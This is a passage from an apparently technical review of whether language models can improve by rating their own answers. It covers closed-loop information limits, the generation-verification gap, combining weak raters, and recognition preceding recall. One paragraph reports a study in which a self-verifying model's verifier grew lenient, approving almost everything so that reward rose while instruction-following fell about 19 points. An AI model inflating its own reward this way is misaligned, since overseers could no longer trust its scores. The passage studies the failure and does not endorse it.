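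The verdicts also carry information in the ordinary sense. An answer has a 30% chance of being right, so before a verdict the uncertainty about whether it is right is 0.88 bits. After the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.65 bits on average. Each verdict therefore carries an average of about 0.24 bits about correctness, even though the formula gives zero for the rater's contribution.

Both figures are correct because they assume different starting points. A verdict provides 0.24 bits of information to someone who knows only that the model is right 30% of the time. It provides none to someone who has already worked out everything the model's weights imply, including how the model would rate its own answers. No real generator is in that second position, because it doesn't compute how it would rate every alternative before writing an answer.

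More generally, accuracy and mutual information are different quantities. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrong has an accuracy of zero, yet it holds complete information about the truth, because anyone can reverse its answers. Training it to reverse them would raise its accuracy to 100% without adding any information. The data processing inequality limits how much information a model holds, but the model can still improve a great deal by using that information better.

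### Information held and information a model can use

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of positions, exactly one of which is marked. A row of eight contains 3 bits of information about where the mark is. A learner with time to check only four positions finds the mark half the time and otherwise learns that it is in one of the other four, so on average it gains 2 bits. If it checks more positions, it gains more information from the same row. The data limit how much a learner can gain, and the amount of computation determines how close it gets to that limit.

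They also tested this with the hidden rules. Every predictor saw the same first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 digits was right 54.4% of the time. A program that searched a list of possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fit the 16 digits was right 74.8% of the time once it could search the longest rules on the list. The program did better without seeing more digits, but it needed the right rule to be on the list, which the researchers had supplied.

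An earlier paper gives usable information a formal definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a family *V* of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(*X*) is the lowest average error (measured in bits) that any predictor in the family can achieve when it guesses *X* without data, and H_V(*X* | *D*) is the lowest it can achieve with the data *D*. The usable information is the difference:

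I_V(*D* → *X*) = H_V(*X*) − H_V(*X* | *D*).

If the family includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, it can be much smaller, and processing the data can increase it. For example, if an encrypted message can in principle be decrypted, it contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the encryption learns almost nothing from it.

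Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, which is misleading because the inequality concerns a different quantity and still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, describes it better, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Rating does something similar for a generator. The model writes several answers, a copy judges each one, and the developer keeps those that pass. This takes far more computation than writing a single answer, but the student can then learn from the result by imitating the filtered data, without repeating the work. The method depends on whether the copy can recognise good answers that the generator doesn't reliably produce, which has to be measured.

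How much a model can gain from rating its own data depends on the task. The question "When was this person born?" doesn't contain its answer, so if the date isn't in the weights, self-rating can't add it. But a mathematics problem determines its own answer. The prime factors of 8,633, for example, can only be 89 and 97, so a person who works them out gains no information in Shannon's sense. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Probe with Participation Trophies* about any problem whose statement fixes the answer. For such problems, the useful question is whether training makes the model better at computing the answer.

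A few bits of outside information can also support a large gain in skill. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games without learning from human games. The rules of a game fit on a page, so by the usual measures AlphaZero took in very little information. The researchers argue that these measures miss what it learned because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could derive perfect play from the rules alone. The loop was open, since the rules decided who won each game, but the number of bits entering it is a poor measure of how much the program improved.

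Computation doesn't always produce data worth learning from. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, updated them 48 times by a fixed rule, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules that are about equally simple, and each dataset took the same computing power to make. One rule gave a repeating pattern that the models learned almost at once. Another gave results that looked random, and the models learned nothing from them. The models slowly built up a good deal of structure only with the third rule, which produced complex but partly predictable patterns.

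### Training on coin tosses

If a model can contain information it doesn't use, training might improve it even when the verdicts are worthless. Mao and colleagues tested this by assigning rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about correctness. They used two snapshots of OLMo-2, an openly published language model. One came from the end of its general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers began adding curated, task-focused data. The researchers trained both snapshots on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each of two sets of answers.

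The earlier snapshot started at 2.5% on mathematics problems and gained 0.6 points on average with one set of answers and 2.9 with the other. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 and 13.7 points. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both, the later snapshot's larger gains must come from what it had already learned.

The best single run took the later snapshot from 13.5% to 80.0%, but choosing the best of 16 runs by test score uses the correct answers, which reintroduces an outside signal. The averages, which are much lower, are a fairer measure. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and mark the final answer. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no run rose above 23% without the instruction. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the required format.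 Song and colleagues also raised this possibility about training rounds in general.

So if a student improves after training on an AI rater's verdicts, that doesn't prove the rater supplied information. This is another reason to use the random control that Lambert recommends.

The gains a model can get from itself also run out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method in which one model writes problems, another solves them, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Accuracy on 500 separate test problems rose from 41.6% after the second round to 43.0% after the fourth, then fell to 28.9% by the last. During that decline, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Both the rise and the fall in accuracy are compatible with the closed-loop limit, which applies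 to information, not accuracy. In a modified version that stopped before the decline, adding outside data raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%.

### When the rater shares the generator's mistake

The example in which filtering raised accuracy from 30% to 63% assumed that the rater accepted every kind of wrong answer equally rarely. A copy of the generator is unlikely to be so even-handed. Suppose 60% of all the model's answers are one particular wrong answer, like "Sydney" for Australia's capital, and the rater accepts it 90% of the time. The other rates stay as they were. Of 1,000 answers:

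| Answer | Written | Acceptance rate | Accepted | Share of accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 80% | 240 | 30% |
| Shared wrong answer | 600 | 90% | 540 | 67.5% |
| Other wrong answers | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.5% |

The accepted data is still 30% right. The rater now accepts 560 of the 700 wrong answers, or 80%, the same rate as for right answers, so its verdict gives no information about correctness. Training on this data would still change the student, because the shared wrong answer has grown from 60% to 67.5% of the data while the other mistakes have fallen from 10% to 2.5%.

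Asking the rater again makes matters worse when the mistake is shared. If the developer keeps only answers that the rater accepts three times in a row, and each verdict is an independent draw at the stated rates, the share of right answers in the original example rises from 63% to about 96%. With the shared mistake, it falls to 26%, because the rater accepts the wrong answer more often than the right one.

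Random errors are much less harmful, even when there are many. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each against lists of criteria. All 16 scorings agreed on every criterion for only 24% of the answers. A model trained with this judge still improved and did well on new kinds of tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the errors cancelling out.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives direct evidence that a model checking its own answers shares some of the mistakes it made in writing them. It examines training in which the same weights write answers and check them against a list of requirements. The verifier can be most overconfident about the answers the generator produces most easily. The reward can also rise either because the answers improve or because the verifier becomes more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. In a plain version of this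 training, the verifier came to approve almost everything, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps, to well below where it began.

Whether filtering helps thus depends on how often the rater accepts right answers and how often it accepts the wrong answers this generator tends to write. A general test of the rater can miss a mistake that it shares with the generator. On a test set without that mistake, the rater in the example would accept 80% of right answers and reject 80% of wrong ones, just as it did when filtering doubled the accuracy. To find the shared mistake, the developer has to test the rater on the generator's answers, using ground truth from an independent source.

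## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Researchers often expect a model to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, because checking seems easier than solving. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, while checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication. Someone who can't fill in a Sudoku grid can still check a finished one for repeated digits.

Computer scientists have a precise version of this intuition. A problem belongs to the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no program can quickly solve every Sudoku on grids of any size, even though a program can quickly check a finished grid.

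The theory compares the best possible programs on ever larger problems, so it doesn't establish how well a language model judges. A language model has to carry out the check itself, token by token, and may overlook a repeated digit or accept a grid because it looks finished. A judge also has to follow whatever method the answer uses and notice errors that look right, whereas a writer can choose a method it knows. Some answers, even short ones, have no quick check. Confirming that no other move in a chess position is better can take as much analysis as finding the best move.

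### Three kinds of gap

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates computational, factual and aesthetic tasks, because judging might be easier for a different reason in each.

In a computational task, such as a puzzle or a maths problem, checking a solution can take fewer steps than finding one. Judging is then easier if the model can carry out the checking steps reliably.

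In a factual task, producing an answer takes recall and judging one takes recognition, a distinction psychologists have long studied in human memory. To answer "What is the capital of Australia?", a model must choose every token correctly from its whole vocabulary, while "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" only requires a choice between "yes" and "no". A model also generally has to learn less to tell right answers from wrong ones than to produce the right ones. But judging is harder when the wrong answer is plausible, so "Sydney" is harder to reject than "banana". When a model rates its own answers, the wrong ones were plausible enough for it to write.

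In an aesthetic task, a judge can recognize that one text is better than another without being able to write either, as people do when they read Shakespeare. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models preferred stronger models' answers to their own. However, developers have no objective measure of quality for these tasks. They can compare a rater's judgments with people's, but if both favor longer answers, the comparison won't reveal that bias.

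### Defining the gap

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as a difference between two averages. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true value of the answers that generator *f* writes. A rater *g* scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight *w*(*y*). For a simple filter, the weight is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The reweighted generator gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

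*f_w*(*y* | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*y*) / (sum of *f*(*y′* | *x*) × *w*(*y′*) over all answers *y′*),

and the gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f_w*) − *J*(*f*).

In self-rating, *f* and *g* are the same model. For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true value, divided by the average weight. So the gap is positive exactly when the rater tends to give more weight to this generator's better answers.

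The formula becomes simpler when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the generator is right with probability *p*, and the rater accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Then

gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In the earlier example, where filtering raised accuracy from 30% to 63%, *p* was 0.3, *a* was 0.8 and *b* was 0.2, so the gap was 33 points. In the example with a shared mistake, *b* was 0.8, the same as *a*, so the gap was zero. The gap is also zero if the generator is always wrong or always right, because filtering can raise accuracy only when there are both correct answers to keep and wrong ones to remove.

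A strong generator's score can't improve much, so its gap is usually small. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by how far the original score was from perfect. If a score rises from 98% to 99%, the gap is one point and the relative gap is 50%.

### What the 2024 study found

In December 2024, Song and colleagues reported measurements on seven series of base models, which have only been through pretraining. They chose base models because later training might already include some self-rating. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

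The researchers scored answers in three ways. In multiple choice, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought scoring, the model wrote a short justification, then a verdict or a grade from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compared answers in pairs, and each winner advanced to the next round.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gains were modest. Qwen-1.5 72B answered 74.6% of the problems correctly, and filtering by its own written verdicts added 3.6 points. In the settings the researchers list, no model gained as much as 8 points from any single scoring method.

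The smallest models gained little or nothing. Qwen-1.5 0.5B answered correctly 11% of the time, but its gap ranged from −3.7 to +0.4 points. Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way because they lack the necessary reasoning and instruction-following abilities. But in their results for one multiple-choice setting, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.3. With chain-of-thought scoring, both gained less than one point.

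How a model was asked to judge answers mattered at larger sizes too. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points under one multiple-choice setting but gained 1.8 when it wrote a justification and a verdict. A developer who tried only that multiple-choice setting might conclude that the model couldn't judge its own answers.

The relative gap tended to grow with pretraining computation. When the Qwen-1.5 models graded answers from 1 to 10, it rose from about zero at 0.5B to 15% at 72B. Song and colleagues describe the rise as steady, although the gap dipped from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4B and 7B models. They suspect that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining computation. The absolute gap showed no clear trend, and the relative gap did not always grow with size among models that developers had trained further as assistants.

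A bigger self-rating model is both a better rater and a better generator, so the researchers also varied the size of each separately. The gap grew when they used a larger rater with the same generator, but shrank when they used a larger generator with the same rater, because the larger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. When a developer scales up a model that rates itself, the first effect widens the gap while the second narrows it.

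### Trivia and Sudoku

The intuition about checking predicts a clear difference between two other tests. Natural Questions asks for facts, and Song and colleagues expected no gap there, since a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. The Sudoku test had 288 four-by-four puzzles, for which checking a finished grid is easy. The Qwen-2 models produced these results:

| Model | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap (points) |
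|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. This supports the prediction, but the researchers report only multiple-choice scores for this test. That was their least reliable method on maths, and written verdicts might have shown a larger gap.

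On Sudoku, filtering would raise the accuracy of the 72B model from 8.8% to about 26%, a much larger improvement than any on GSM8K. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a four-by-four grid only means looking for repeated digits among 16 cells. Size alone didn't guarantee a gain, since among the 70B Llama models, Llama-3.1 gained 5.5 points while Llama-3 and Llama-2 each lost almost one.

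Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking maths but few of anyone checking a Sudoku. If so, whether a model has learned to perform a check matters more than how easy the check is in theory.

### Repeated rounds

The researchers then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, on the GSM8K answers the models had accepted, and repeated the process. With written verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. With multiple-choice scoring, which they tested on the 7B model, the gap disappeared after one round.

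The formula for right-or-wrong answers suggests why. Each round removes mistakes the rater can recognise, so the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones it accepts. This raises *b* towards *a* and closes the gap, even if many answers are still wrong.

The variety of answers also fell. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small *k* because the model became more reliable, but fell for large *k* because the model no longer produced some correct answers it used to find occasionally.

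To find the cause, they repeated the experiment on the 7B model with different raters. Variety did not fall when they kept answers according to the true labels, but it fell again when the 72B model, a better rater, rated the answers. This suggests that filtering alone doesn't cause the loss. The likely cause is that imperfect raters, including the 72B model, accept some wrong answers, and training then concentrates on them.

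The R-Zero experiment by Wang and colleagues, which treated the most frequent answer as correct, followed a similar course. In one version of this process, which theorists call sharpening, a model moves probability onto answers it already rates highly.

### Models that write better than they judge

Some evidence suggests that judging an answer is not easier than producing one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people two versions of the same tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version they wrote an answer, and crowd workers decided whether it was acceptable. In the other they picked the correct answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing.

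The models' accuracy also depended heavily on which wrong options they were given. On a test with news summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. In another experiment, models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

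West and colleagues suggest that this happens because training directly rewards a model for reproducing text that resembles expert writing, and rewards understanding only as far as it helps the model do so.

Their comparison with people shows that a model can be a worse judge than a person who writes equally well, but it does not measure the gap as Song and colleagues define it. A model that writes acceptable summaries 90% of the time could still raise that share by filtering, as long as it accepts good summaries more often than bad ones. The test with subtle errors is more worrying for self-rating, because a strong generator's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

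### Combining weak raters

If one rater is unreliable, a developer can use several. Song and colleagues tried a simple version, keeping only answers that passed all three of their checks (multiple choice, a written verdict and a grade). For Qwen-1.5 7B, this raised the gap from 7.5 points with the best single check to 9.1. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the multiple-choice check was harmful, and the combination lost 5.6 points. Combining raters therefore works better if the developer knows which ones to trust.

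Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, developed a method called Weaver for estimating this with very few labels. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They then used 33 other models, none larger than 72B, to score the answers, and picked one answer to each question:

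| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer written | 68.4% |
| Self-verification by the generator | 68.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most frequent answer | 72.2% |
| One leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect rater | 91.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 66.9% for self-verification, which doesn't match its four separate results.)

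In the Weaver paper's title, "gap" means the distance between the chosen answers and those a perfect rater would choose, so a smaller gap is better. Weaver reduces it from 23.5 points to 4.2. Song and colleagues use "gap" to mean the gain over the generator's first answer. Weaver produces a gain of 19.3 points, while self-verification produces no gain.

Weaver estimates a rater's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose half the answers are right, and two raters each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% for two raters that decide by coin toss. The extra agreement shows that the first two raters' decisions depend on something in common, which the method assumes is correctness.

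In detail, let *Y* = 1 mean that an answer is right and *Y* = 0 that it is wrong, and let *S_i* and *S_j* be the verdicts of two raters. The method assumes that

P(*S_i*, *S_j*) = P(*S_i* | *Y* = 1) P(*S_j* | *Y* = 1) P(*Y* = 1) + P(*S_i* | *Y* = 0) P(*S_j* | *Y* = 0) P(*Y* = 0).

The scores give the left-hand side, and a labelled sample of 1% of the questions gives the overall share of right answers, P(*Y* = 1). The researchers then look for the accuracies that best fit all pairs of raters. They discard low-quality raters and combine the remaining verdicts by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to more accurate raters.

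The weak point is the assumption that raters make independent errors. If many raters make the same mistake, their agreement looks like accuracy. Models from different companies do share mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed together on questions about market prices more than twice as often as chance would predict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw smaller gains from each additional rater, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

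The 87.7% figure has other limitations. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, so a generator can pick the right letter by luck. The researchers also tried grouping questions by how often the generator was right, which requires true labels, so a developer without them could not get any gain from that step. Weaver performed poorly on harder competition problems, where few of the sampled answers were right.

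Still, the result doesn't depend on having raters much larger than the generator. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B and raters no larger than 8B, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for picking the most frequent answer. The raters added outside knowledge, since each had its own training. This is evidence that many imperfect raters can do well together, but it provides little evidence about a model that rates its own answers without other raters.

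### Recent models and facts

The generator in the Weaver tests dates from 2024. Davidson and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 3 family, on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked the models for each fact directly, and also asked them to judge a correct and an altered version of it.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores instead, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones, an average of 84%. The 50% and 84% aren't directly comparable, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a score. A model that knew half the scores and guessed on the rest would average 75%. GPT-5.4 did better, so it apparently recognised some scores that it couldn't recall.

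Increasing the models' reasoning effort barely changed their recall or overall judgement, so the gap between the two remained. More reasoning did make OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements. Smaller, distilled versions had a wider gap than their larger counterparts.

This seems to contradict the near-zero gap on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues explain the difference by how often a fact appears in training. In their experiments, a model learns to recognise a fact before it can produce it, and production later catches up. They suggest that Qwen-2 had already reached this last stage. But the 72B model still got most of the questions wrong, so production can't have caught up on all those facts.

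Another explanation is that the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied altered facts, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. A model that remembers only that the home team won can reject an altered score in which the home team lost, but not its own wrong guess if that guess also has the home team winning. So GPT-5.4 may recognise facts it can't recall and still gain little from rating its own answers.

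The older pattern therefore partly holds. Self-rating without extra training still added nothing in the Weaver comparison, and the choice of rater still mattered a great deal. For factual questions, the claim that models are no better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them now looks too broad. The sizes at which the 2024 models began to gain are a poor guide to current models, because developers now train models to judge answers as well as produce them, as Shao and colleagues did with their proof-writing model.

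### Judging without knowing the answer

A rater can produce a positive gap by ruling out a wrong answer, even if it doesn't know the right one, a case the copying objection leaves out. Suppose a generator is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" half the time and "Canberra" and "Melbourne" a quarter of the time each. The rater knows only that the capital isn't Sydney, so it rejects every "Sydney" and accepts the rest. The share of right answers rises from 25% to 50% among those accepted, although the rater couldn't have named the capital and "Canberra" came from the generator.

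Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million weights to predict Weaver's combined scores. The model reads a question and an answer and returns only a score. On data it had not trained on, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. Its weights may contain some knowledge of the subjects, but it can't write an answer for a student to copy.

This reply to the objection works only where the gap is positive, which depends on the combination of rater, generator and task. On Natural Questions, the Qwen-2 models' scores were almost no use for improving their answers, so the objection stands there. With Qwen-1.5 14B and multiple-choice scoring, the filtered maths answers were worse than the originals. Even where a model gains from rating itself, the limit on a closed loop still applies.

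## Do models learn to verify before they can generate?

Models apparently do learn to verify facts before they can generate them. When Davidson and colleagues taught language models made-up facts, the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. This matters for self-rating because a model at that stage might be able to use what it recognises to improve what it says.

### Teaching invented facts

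Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts because it is nearly impossible to count how often a model saw a real one in training. There were 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and the researchers fine-tuned eight models on these 1,500 sentences. They used two models from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), one with 3 to 4 billion weights and one with 11 to 14 billion.

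The training data contained statements but no questions. After each training pass, the researchers asked the models to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, and separately to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. Since models tend to agree with whatever they read, each judgment was tested with two questions, one asking whether the answer was correct and one asking whether it was incorrect. The models also had to reject wrong pairings, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria.

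Judging improved first in all four families at both sizes. For a while, models could judge the facts well above chance but state almost none of them. With more training, their answers usually caught up, sooner in the larger models, although the smaller Phi-4 model's never fully did. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't know that the model could judge facts much better than it could state them.

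The wrong pairings were fairly easy to reject, however. A model may know enough about malaria to doubt that Hoibalbali cures it without having learned what Hoibalbali does cure. The researchers didn't pair an invented cure with the wrong invented disease because they thought such a question had no well-defined answer. So the test can't rule out that a model early in training accepts any pairing of invented names it has seen, and some of the early recognition may be just familiarity.

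### Forgetting and updating

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off. That ability stayed higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer before the switch. So a model that no longer gives a correct answer may still judge it correct.

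In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence, then continued training. The models began giving the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer had become wrong, and they point out that real updates seldom indicate this either.

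They looked for the same effect in GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's chart position when the song had held that position in a nearby week than when the song was picked at random from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because a model that merely confuses dates would make the same mistake.

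### From lottery numbers to share prices

Outsiders can't control a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues compared topics that get different amounts of coverage. Many publications report the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, fewer report basketball scores, and hardly anyone discusses old lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor judge the most obscure facts, could judge but not state those with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for the best-covered ones. The years for which they could do both went further back for the S&P 500 than for basketball, and they never fully reached that stage for lottery numbers.

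This matches the order in the controlled experiment, but the amount of coverage is a guess and the topics also differ in difficulty. A false index value was within 2% of the true one, while a false basketball score was off by 1 to 10 points.

To show what GPT-5.4's verdicts on the 2013 basketball scores would mean for users, the researchers imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each claim, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 17.6%. These figures follow from the model's rates of accepting right scores (80%) and rejecting wrong ones (88%) if the two verdicts are independent (0.80 × 0.88 is about 0.70). If the model tends to get both claims about the same game wrong, it will accept only Bob's claim more than 2.4% of the time.

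How useful such a judge is also depends on how many wrong answers it sees. Let α be the share of wrong answers among those it judges. Its accuracy is then

*U_V* = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer).

Davidson and colleagues subtract from this accuracy the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. If half the claims are wrong, GPT-5.4's accuracy is 84%, 34 points better than that strategy. If only a tenth are wrong, its accuracy is about 81%, which is worse than the 90% a user would get by believing every claim.

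The correction matters for small models too. Averaged over the three topics, the full GPT-5.4 stated 45% of the facts and judged 73% correctly, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, stated almost none and judged 39% correctly, a wider gap of 39 points, but its judging was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A wider gap therefore doesn't always mean that a model recognises facts it can't state.

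### Why the trivia test found almost no gap

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between verification and generation on Natural Questions, which is odd if models recognise facts before they can state them. The explanation from Davidson and colleagues, that the models could already state the facts they recognised, doesn't cover the many questions that even the largest model got wrong.

Their account of learning can still explain the result if the model had barely seen the remaining facts and so could neither state nor recognise them. The gap would then be small at any level of accuracy. But the gap was close to zero at all four sizes, although the larger models knew many more of the answers. Very few facts could have been at the middle stage in any of the four models, which seems unlikely if facts pass through it gradually.

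The source of the answers probably matters more, since only Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that almost never writes the right answer can't benefit much from recognising it. Suppose a model accepts 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, as GPT-5.4 did with the basketball scores, but writes the right answer only once in 1,000 attempts. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises the share that are right from 0.1% to about 0.7%. So self-rating can achieve very little at the stage when a model's ability to recognise right answers is furthest ahead of its ability to write them.

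If the model writes the right answer half the time, the same acceptance rates would raise its accuracy to 87%, provided its own mistakes are as easy to reject as the altered scores.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested both situations on the same facts. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions, such as who a person's spouse is or which company makes a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right, and used it to pick one answer per question:

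| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Classifier's favourite among the samples | 23.7% |
| Classifier's favourite, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing among the model's own answers improved on the usual method by only 2.5 points, but the gain was 10.8 points when the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any sample.

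Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, so the classifier also missed many right answers that the model did write. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these were lucky guesses. If so, the model had no knowledge that could have helped the classifier pick them out.

These results support the idea that the source of the answers explains much of the disagreement, but the classifier differs from an ordinary AI rater because it learned from answers with correct labels and used information that may not appear in the model's responses. For example, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a 76% probability as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The classifier ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first. When the researchers asked the model directly whether each answer was true, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability.

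Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Neither Song and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues report both kinds of test on the same model and facts. The later study also used models trained to follow instructions and had them reason before judging, while the trivia test did neither.

### Can practice at judging improve a model's answers?

A model that judges better might also answer better, since it could notice mistakes while working on a problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions.

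In each round, the copy learning to judge wrote several solutions to each problem. A program labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. The researchers dropped any problem for which every solution was wrong, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest. The copy then judged these solutions and received a reward for each verdict that matched the program's label, but none for solving a problem.

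They also trained a version that alternated between solving and judging. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the average length of its responses in tokens:

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
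| 7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

The copies trained to judge did about as well as the copies trained to solve, and their responses were much shorter. Chen and colleagues think the copies trained to judge had learned to check their work only when it was likely to be wrong. In a separate test, they gave the models partly finished solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes. The model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the original model or the one trained to solve.

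The averages leave out the original models, so they don't show how much either kind of training helped. Chen and colleagues do report the original 1.5B model's accuracy on four of the tests, scoring the most frequent of several answers. Training to judge raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.2% on one test, from 22.4% to 25.8% on another and from 14.3% to 16.2% on a third, with no change on the fourth. Training to solve helped even less on these tests, so matching it required only a small improvement.

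Training to judge also made the model's verdicts more useful. Combining them with the vote among answers improved the trained model's accuracy on three of the four tests. The original model gained almost nothing from its own verdicts, and on one test they lowered its accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7%.

Chen and colleagues also claim that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it a better judge. Their results for judging another model's solutions support this at the two smaller model sizes. At 7B, however, training to solve raised judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training to judge, which raised it to 69.5%. They tested nothing larger, so it is unclear whether the claim holds for bigger models.

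### Learning from feedback on mistakes

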